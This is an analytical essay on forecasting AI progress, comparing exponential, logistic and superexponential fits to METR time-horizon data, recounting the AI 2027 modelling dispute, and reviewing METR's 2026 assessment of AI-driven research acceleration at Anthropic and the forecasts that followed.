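An early gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) doesn't show that progress was abrupt either, since steady but unexpectedly fast progress could have produced the same result. The medal was a surprise, as prediction markets had rated gold unlikely that year, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the ability was not new, because in May 2025 Google had announced that one of its models had solved a fairly hard problem from the American olympiad.

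A bet on economic growth would come closer to the real disagreement, but it is hard to write one that Yudkowsky could collect on. Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 in which the world economy grows by more than 10% a year. If Yudkowsky is right, everyone may die before it is clear that this growth won't happen. Christiano proposed to concede once the end of the world looked too close to allow four such years, though he admitted that being paid then would be unsatisfying.

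## Is AI progress exponential, and what if it is not?

Even without sudden jumps, AI could improve along very different paths. Forecasters who extrapolate METR's time horizons usually assume exponential growth, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals. If future doublings take more or less time than past ones, the date when AI can finish a month-long project could move by years.

### Four growth curves

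Let *H*(*t*) be the time horizon after *t* months and *H*₀ the horizon at the start.

- Exponential growth has a constant doubling time *T*, so *H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*). It forms a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic axis.
- Logistic growth begins almost exponentially, then slows and levels off at a ceiling *K*, so *H*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + *e*^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))). The horizon gains the most hours per month at the inflection point *m*, when it is half of *K*.
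- Superexponential growth has doublings that keep getting shorter. Many curves do this. If each doubling takes a fraction *α* less time than the one before, *H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × (1 − *αt*/*T*)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − *α*)), where *T* is the length of the first doubling.
- Piecewise exponential growth switches from one doubling time, *T*₁, to another, *T*₂, at some date *b*. After that date, *H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*b*/*T*₁ + (*t* − *b*)/*T*₂).

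Unlike a benchmark score, a time horizon has no maximum, so someone who fits a logistic curve to it is claiming that AI capability itself will level off.

Early data can't show where a logistic curve will level off. Long before the inflection point, the curve is almost exactly the exponential *K* × *e*^(−*rm*) × *e*^(*rt*), where *K* is the ceiling, *m* is the inflection date, *r* is the growth rate and *t* is time. *K* and *m* affect this early curve only through the product *K* × *e*^(−*rm*), so a high ceiling with a late inflection can look the same as a low ceiling with an early one.

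The table below compares three curves that start at one hour and take about four months to double for the first time.

| Months | Logistic, ceiling of 256 hours | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 hours | 2 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 8 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 7.8 | 8 | 10.4 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | 29 |
| 20 | 29 | 32 | 96 |
| 28 | 86 | 128 | about 2,750 |

After a year, the three horizons are between 7.8 and 10.4 hours. METR (2026) reports that its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so its measurements could hardly distinguish these curves even after 16 months.

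METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), used an exponential curve because it fitted the data for the 12 leading models very well with only two adjustable numbers. A more flexible curve would probably have fitted noise. The study called it "essentially impossible to predict" whether or when horizons would level off.

Jonas Moss found the same problem in newer data. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), he fitted four curves that matched METR's results about equally well. The table gives his average dates for when models reach a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, which some forecasters associate with fully automated coding.

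| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Superexponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Superexponential (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The data barely changed the range of dates he had assumed, so they contained almost no information about when, or whether, that would happen.

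### From one hour to 128 hours

Seven doublings take a one-hour horizon to 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. Another seven take it to 16,384 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

| Growth | Months to 128 hours | Months to 16,384 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 49 | 98 |
| Doubles every 4 months | 28 | 56 |
| Doubles every 89 days | 20 | 41 |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less | 21 | 31 |

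With shrinking doublings, the time for *n* of them is *T* × (1 − (1 − *α*)^*n*) / *α*. For seven doublings this is 4 × (1 − 0.9^7) / 0.1, or about 21 months. As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* approaches zero, so any number of doublings fits within 4 / 0.1 = 40 months. Under this formula the horizon becomes infinite at 40 months, so a forecaster can use the curve only as an approximation for a limited period.

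The curve with a constant 89-day doubling time and the one with a shrinking doubling time reach 128 hours within a month of each other, but they reach 16,384 hours ten months apart. A forecaster interested only in the 128-hour target hardly needs to choose between them.

### METR's measurements

METR first found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a 3.3-fold increase per year. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with more tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. These rates imply sevenfold and seventeenfold growth per year, so the growth estimate depends heavily on the starting year.

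METR's statistical method also affected the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the method had made every model's estimated success rate fall too gradually as tasks got longer, which exaggerated the 50% horizons of the strongest models and generally lowered 80% horizons. The correction cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to about a month of progress at a doubling time of 89 days.

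A bigger problem is the shortage of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. The newer set includes tasks of up to 30 hours, but METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. The lengths of many long tasks are also uncertain. In a discussion of Moss's analysis, a statistician who works with METR said that people had been timed on only about five of the 30 longest tasks. METR relied on estimates for the rest.

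METR's chart ends in May 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The chart can't show whether the trend has sped up or slowed down since then.

Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found that horizons for tasks in which a model uses a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons for both kinds of work doubled every four months, screen-based work would be about two years behind, but nobody has established that they improve at the same rate.

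### The same progress in different units

Time horizons have grown exponentially, while the best ECI score has risen roughly linearly. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that the two measures show essentially the same progress in different units.

The two models have almost the same mathematical form. Epoch AI's model is

score = *σ*(*α* × (capability − difficulty)),

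and METR's is

chance of success = *σ*(*β* × (log horizon − log task length)),

where *σ* is the logistic function. The logarithm of the horizon takes the place of capability. If capability rises by the same amount each year, the horizon is multiplied by the same factor each year.

Lewis also found that each additional 6 percentage points on METR's set of tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. Three successive gains of 6 points would look like steady progress on a chart of scores, while a one-hour horizon would grow to two hours, then four, then eight.

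He suggests that horizons grow exponentially because the time people need for a task rises much faster than its difficulty. A mathematics student might solve in an hour a problem that takes a novice weeks of study, yet few people would call the student hundreds of times more capable.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If hours measured capability directly, the 426-minute gain from this ordinary product update would be a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. But employers pay for work by the hour, so hours may be the right unit for estimating how much labour AI can replace.

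Task length may not track difficulty evenly either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results in October, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their method was better than the standard one at predicting results on unseen tasks, on all 12 measures they used.

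An AI that improved steadily would pass quickly through that flat stretch, and its horizon would seem to accelerate. This mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend as a whole. But they warn that similar flat or steep stretches could exist beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks.

Changing the units used to measure AI progress can turn a straight line into a curve, but it doesn't change the date on which AI first completes a particular task. A forecaster can use either scale to predict when AI will be able to do a job, provided they know the value the job requires on that scale.

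### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster rate had lasted but hadn't increased further. METR's time horizons also began growing faster around 2024, and the two results seem to confirm each other.

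Lewis thinks both may come partly from the choice of tests. METR combined very short tasks with longer ones, and its scores began to rise faster around when models mastered the short ones. If the longer tasks separate strong from weak models more sharply, steady improvement would make scores rise faster. The ECI gained many new reasoning benchmarks from 2024 onwards, and on average these distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. WeirdML, a single machine learning benchmark, showed no acceleration.

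Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Another plausible cause is that AI companies introduced reasoning models at about the same time, and these were much better at multi-step problems. Even if he is right, the faster rate is still the better guide to METR's next few measurements, because METR is now testing models on the longer tasks. Moss used only the newer data and estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1.

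AI revenue, a measure independent of benchmarks, has also accelerated. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total would accelerate as Anthropic's share of it grew, even if both rates stayed constant.

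Suppose one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold every year. Over three years, their combined revenue goes from $10 billion to $37 billion, $181 billion and then $1,243 billion. The total grows by a factor of 3.7, then 4.9, then 6.9, even though each company's growth rate stays constant. A benchmark index can accelerate in the same way if the skills that improve fastest gain weight in it.

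### Reasons to expect slower growth

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of METR's 15 leading models and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their curve fitted the horizons much more closely than METR's exponential did, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They minimised errors in the horizon itself, which gives the longest horizons the most weight, whereas METR minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm.

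New results soon contradicted the simple logistic curve. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the horizon could not double again after June 2025. METR's January 2026 estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 214 minutes, which would put the ceiling at about seven hours at most. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR's later correction of up to 20% is far too small to close that gap.

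Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which an AI system's basic ability and reasoning ability follow separate logistic curves, which are multiplied together. Reasoning can keep the total growing rapidly while basic ability levels off. They put the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Their forecast begins to fall below METR's exponential in July 2026, but METR's chart ends in May, so it can't show which is right.

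Another study, *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025), found that a series of logistic curves described AI's past development better than a single exponential or logistic curve. Past breakthroughs may well have followed this pattern, but we can't tell from the fit when the next one will come.

#### Reasoning and its cost

The rapid growth since 2024 may depend on methods that companies can't keep expanding as fast. If a developer raises the share of training compute spent on reinforcement learning from 1% to 50%, that training grows fiftyfold with no increase in total compute. After that, it can at most double unless total compute grows. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that this limit will bring the doubling time back towards seven months in 2026 or 2027.

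Such a slowdown wouldn't undo the earlier gains. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months produce 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the old rate. Models would still have horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied, a level that trend would have taken two more years to reach.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks recent progress has come mainly from letting models reason for longer when they answer, and he expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. A developer pays for training once, but a model that reasons ten times as long costs about ten times as much every time it runs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has challenged Ord's view.

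Running costs still have a lot of room to rise. Todd estimates that AI can do a one-hour coding task for $0.30, compared with $30 for a person. If AI's costs rose a hundredfold, it would lose its price advantage on that task. METR's horizons wouldn't show this, because they don't account for how long the AI takes.

#### Money, power and chips

The computing power used for AI has grown three- to fourfold a year. If it grows 3.5-fold a year while the price of computing falls at its historical rate of 30% a year, spending must rise about 2.5-fold each year. A company that spends $10 billion today would have to spend about $150 billion in three years and nearly $900 billion in five. It would also need far more electricity and chips, and power stations and chip factories take years to build. In early 2026 the rental price of computing rose by 30% in four months, according to Todd, so demand was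 already growing faster than supply.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what would happen if growth in computing power slowed. They assumed that better algorithms come from experiments, and that computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run. It follows that

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth),

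with each kind of growth measured as a rate. If computing power grows at half its former rate, a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon starts shorter, so more of its growth has to happen during the slow period.

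When Whitfill and colleagues checked their model on two families of language models, horizons rose fairly regularly with training compute, though they levelled off somewhat at the top. A larger doubt comes from 2024, when horizons began to grow faster without a matching increase in compute growth. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research by doing researchers' work.

Many forecasters seem to expect a considerable slowdown. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success in 2030. The record at the time was 2.4 doublings short of that, so the forecast implies that each doubling takes at least 18 months, far longer than even the old trend of seven months. Most of these experts may not have worked out the doubling time their dates imply.

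### Reasons to expect faster-than-exponential growth

The length of the tasks an AI can complete could grow rapidly if it gets better at correcting its own mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and any unrepaired mistake ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete with 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the rate of unrepaired mistakes, which is about 69 steps if it repairs none of them and 690 if it repairs 90%.

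| Mistakes repaired | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|
| None | 69 |
| 50% | 138 |
| 90% | 693 |
| 99% | 6,931 |

Raising the repair rate from 90% to 99% multiplies the horizon by ten. If the rate rose steadily to 100%, the horizon would become infinite in a finite time. But the last few kinds of mistake may be the hardest to notice, in which case the repair rate would rise more and more slowly.

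Todd reports a related argument that an AI with the planning skills for multi-week projects should also manage multi-month ones. A commenter replied that a junior programmer who can deliver a large feature alone isn't automatically as good as a senior one at planning a million-line project over several years. Long projects may require skills that short ones don't, as well as more persistence.

#### The dispute over AI 2027

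The forecast behind *AI 2027* gave roughly 40% probability to superexponential growth in time horizons. In that version, the 80% horizon starts at 15 minutes in 2025, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal objected to both the curve and the arguments for it.

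With these numbers, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, whatever its starting value. A reader started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a difference of 36 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, those doublings would add more than 13 years. But the simulation's most likely date for an AI that outperforms human programmers was still mid-2026, with a median of 2035.

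The 10% reduction therefore matters a great deal, but the original forecast treated it as certain.

| Reduction per doubling | Months until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90 |
| 10% | 45 |
| 15% | 30 |
| 20% | 22.5 |

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, added uncertainty about this number in a later version.

One argument for the curve was that AI companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. As titotal points out, this implies slower progress. If one model waited seven months for release and its successor only one, the models were finished six months further apart than their release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

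The forecasters also thought that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks, because the second jump requires fewer new skills. This is consistent with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, since each jump takes about six doublings and 0.9^6 is about 0.5. titotal doubts the premise, because language models learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects. The recent speed-up doesn't show that doublings will keep getting faster, since horizons could have moved to a faster exponential and stayed there.

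Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for finding the errors and promised to correct most of them. They maintained that superexponential growth was plausible and that the criticisms didn't overturn their main conclusion about how soon AI might outperform human programmers. They also defended publishing an imperfect model, saying it lets critics see where the dates come from. *The practical value of flawed models*, another blogger's response, accepts that the curve is poorly justified but agrees that such models can be useful. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model must match past data.

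Titotal has the better argument about this particular curve. The forecasters can reasonably continue to assign some probability to faster-than-exponential growth, but they had little evidence for a fixed 10% reduction.

#### What happened to the 80% horizon

METR's later results don't show whether growth is exponential or superexponential. In May 2026, about 14.5 months after the release of a Claude model with a 15-minute horizon, METR measured Mythos's 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Over that period, the *AI 2027* superexponential curve reaches 3.2 hours, and an exponential with the same initial doubling time reaches 2.3. But an exponential that doubles every four months reaches 3.1 hours, so the result is not evidence that doublings are getting shorter.

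Todd proposed Mythos as a test of whether progress was accelerating. He estimated from other benchmarks that its 80% horizon should be about six hours, which would have been six months of progress in two months. The actual horizon was about three hours. Users discussing *METR Time Horizons* had already noticed that Opus 4.6 was well above the earlier trend at 50% success but roughly on trend at 80%. A forecaster who looked only at 50% horizons would have seen a stronger case for acceleration.

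### When the trend changes

A forecaster can measure the slope of the present trend well and still not know how long the trend will last. The table below shows how long seven doublings would take, using Moss's estimate of 4.3 months per doubling and his 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. For a slowdown, it assumes a return to the old rate of one doubling every seven months.

| Growth | Months for seven doublings | Months for fourteen |
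|---|---|---|
| Constant, 3.7 months per doubling | 26 | 52 |
| Constant, 4.3 months | 30 | 60 |
| Constant, 5.1 months | 36 | 71 |
| Slows after four doublings | 38 | 87 |
| Slows after one doubling | 46 | 95 |
| First takes 4.3 months, each later one 10% less | 22 | 33 |

If growth stays exponential, uncertainty about the slope leaves a ten-month range for the date when seven doublings are complete. The range widens to 24 months if we allow for a slowdown after the first doubling or for doubling times that steadily shorten. For fourteen doublings, the range is 20 months if growth stays exponential and more than five years if we allow for those changes. If horizons level off below the target, they never reach it.

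The shape of growth matters less for nearby targets than for distant ones. For a one-month horizon, Moss's average dates on the exponential and quadratic curves are ten months apart, which is less than the 14-month width of his 95% interval on the exponential curve. For a 125-year horizon, the averages are 31 months apart and the interval is 28 months wide.

A wrong assumption about the growth curve distorts a long-range forecast more than an error in the current horizon does. METR estimates Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 42 minutes, while Moss's calculations range from five to 110 minutes. Those extremes are about 4.5 doublings apart, so if the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, choosing one over the other shifts every later milestone by about 19 months. If the doubling time lengthens from 4.3 to seven months, every further doubling adds 2.7 months to the delay.

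## Did models of AI speeding up AI research foresee the acceleration of 2026?

The AI Futures Project, whose superexponential curve titotal criticised, also models a possible cause of faster progress. If AI can do some AI research, each improvement in AI may help bring the next one sooner. In November 2026 METR concluded that this was probably already happening at Anthropic, and the effect was larger than was likely so soon under AI Futures' model.

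### The feedback loop

AI researchers think of an idea for an improvement, write code to test it, run the experiment on a cluster of chips and decide what to try next. An AI model that writes the code lets the same people test more ideas in a month. They find more improvements and use them to train a better model, which can take over more of the research. The extreme case, in which AI designs its successors with little or no human help, is called recursive self-improvement.

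Progress speeds up only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. They also need computing power. O'Shei points out in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (2026) that a team writing and debugging code several times faster still has to wait for cluster time, electricity and clean data before it knows whether an idea works.

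An invented example shows how these factors interact. Suppose one step of progress takes 12 months. After each step, AI makes research 50% faster, but the next step needs 20% more work. The second step then takes 12 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 9.6 months. The table compares this with a case where the work grows by 80% per step, and with one where a shortage of computing power limits the gain in research speed to 22%.

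| Step | 50% faster, 20% more work | 50% faster, 80% more work | 22% faster, 20% more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 17.3 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 20.7 | 11.4 |

AI helps in all three cases, but progress accelerates sharply in only one, so showing that AI makes researchers more productive does not prove an intelligence explosion.

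### Why 1.7 times the productivity is not 1.7 times the progress

It is easy to confuse how much faster researchers work with how much faster AI improves. Suppose half of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which continue to grow at the old rate, and half comes from better algorithms. Suppose also that research on algorithms depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments. If computing power for experiments doesn't change, the pace of that research rises with the square root of productivity, so

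overall speed-up = ½ + ½ × √(productivity gain).

| Productivity of researchers | Progress in algorithms | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 times |
| 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Under these assumptions, researchers would have to become almost six times as productive for AI to improve 1.7 times as fast. The last row uses the 12-fold gain that Anthropic employees reported in October 2026. It gives an overall speed-up close to METR's estimate, but this is weak evidence because the result depends on the assumed exponent. If research speed rose with productivity to the power 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same 12-fold gain would make overall progress only 1.55 times as fast.

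### AI 2027 and its revisions

AI Futures published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI assistants make a leading company's progress in algorithms 50% faster by early 2026. AI automates coding in early 2027, then takes over research and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Several of its authors thought this was plausible, but their median forecasts were later.

Around the turn of 2026, they moved their forecasts later. Their new model put full automation of coding in the early 2030s. They also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months, and the events it places in December 2027 would happen around mid-2029.

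The forecasts moved earlier again in April 2026, when time horizons were doubling about every four months, and once more in August. By then Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on its AIs alone for research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

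Each of these reversals followed new data, and coherent forecasters can change direction several times, as the earlier example of Ruth showed. The August forecast is the most useful one to score, because it came from an explicit model less than three months before METR's results.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also conducted about 15 interviews, according to METR's account in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they neither requested nor received access to the unreleased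 models.

The main public evidence for the acceleration is a chart of Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). On these benchmarks, Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power Anthropic used for training did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

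The timing fits this guess: Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that progress sped up around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. But another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI. They told METR that AI mainly assisted human researchers and was only beginning to make major contributions by itself.

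Based on all the evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were around 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They found no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would stop progress within the next 12 months. They were not confident about this, because their view of these bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

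### How strong is the evidence?

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it free access to their models. Its independence makes its conclusion more credible than a company's own claim, but outsiders still have to trust its judgement, especially on the 80% figure.

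The chart's confidence interval also leaves out important doubts. Brinsa explains that it covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Rodriguez says almost every version of the analysis showed progress at around twice the old rate, but the range Brinsa gives is too wide for the chart alone to support that much confidence.

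The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic may have accelerated less on open-ended work, where someone has to decide which problems are worth solving. But the index can also miss progress. METR found that scores on mathematics benchmarks were not rising much faster than before, even while AI was helping to solve Millennium problems.

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its later progress look more impressive. The acceleration looked smaller when METR compared Anthropic with other companies rather than with its own past. Anthropic may have been catching up, or it may have done less than its rivals to tune its models to the tests.

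The 12-fold productivity gain is the weakest evidence. It comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which staff voted with emoji. METR (2026) had already criticised a more formal survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's trial with experienced programmers also showed how badly people can judge AI's effect on their own speed.

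### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the acceleration is plausibly due to AI rather than, for example, extra computing power (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

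In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In a private version of the report, it said the overall factor plausibly exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

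The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. But readers who saw only "less than two" could reasonably have assumed 1.2 or 1.5, and a forecaster who did so would have started from too low a figure. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public document "overall understates" the acceleration.

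Anthropic's position then changed quickly. In an early November filing for its stock market listing, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thought Anthropic had already met it. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic says in a later filing that it has now crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. McCandlish had also promised an analysis of the company's progress within weeks of METR's report, including how it measured up against the policy.

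### A result with less than a 4% chance

Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's two estimates that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. This is close to the factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, that results if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. The group calls this speedup AI-attributable acceleration, and it puts Anthropic about five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, put the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 times by November 2026 at less than 4%. If the estimate is right, the result carried more than 4.6 bits of surprise. That is more than AI's Olympiad gold carried for the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, but less than it carried for the superforecasters.

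But nobody has observed the 1.7 directly. If the true overall acceleration were 1.3, the low figure METR mentions, and AI's share were still 80%, AI-attributable acceleration would be only about 1.2. And for someone who starts at 4%, or odds of 24 to 1 against, METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely with such an acceleration as without it just to bring the probability to 50%. The unredacted evidence may be that strong, but the public chart probably isn't.

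Others were surprised too. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power meant that other inputs would have to grow enormously to produce one. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, and said after the report that he had been seriously wrong. In spring, Todd had considered whether AI was already making Anthropic's researchers much faster, but found other explanations for the company's progress more plausible. One was that Mythos was a much bigger model, since it cost about five times as much to use.

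The blogger thezvi was surprised mainly that everyone else was surprised. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. Attentive forecasters could have revised their dates then. However, AI Futures made its August forecast before that document came out, so its model could not take the estimate into account.

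### The new forecasts

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They used several methods to estimate the date. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. METR's report was the biggest single reason for their forecasts.

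| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much each extra ECI point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| A simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
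| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match an acceleration of 1.7 times | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them rely on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic. An error in either would shift several dates together. Davidson's model also assumes that better software alone can keep the feedback loop going, which is one of the main points in dispute.

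The February 2027 date also depends on how long the acceleration has been building up. Keeping only the runs that also had an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.2 times in May moved the predictions later, because most runs that reached 1.7 by November had been growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months implies.

The group hasn't settled on an explanation for its error. It tried changing the model's parameters and structure, but calls this analysis highly preliminary. One leading explanation is that the model underestimated how much AI systems speed up research when they are close to fully automating coding. The data suggest that each additional ECI point has recently raised research speed by a larger factor than before. If the model assigned most of the speedup to full automation, it would have predicted too little acceleration in 2026.

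It would be easy to trust these forecasts too much. The authors admit that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. They also moved their dates later and then earlier within a single year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

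Some forecasters outside the group also reacted strongly. According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris now sees about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, who had argued against Yudkowsky that AI would transform the economy gradually, now expects very rapid progress very soon.

### A one-off jump or a faster trend?

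The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the public chart exaggerates the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If we allow for that jump, the underlying trend is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3, at the top of the range Greenblatt expected.

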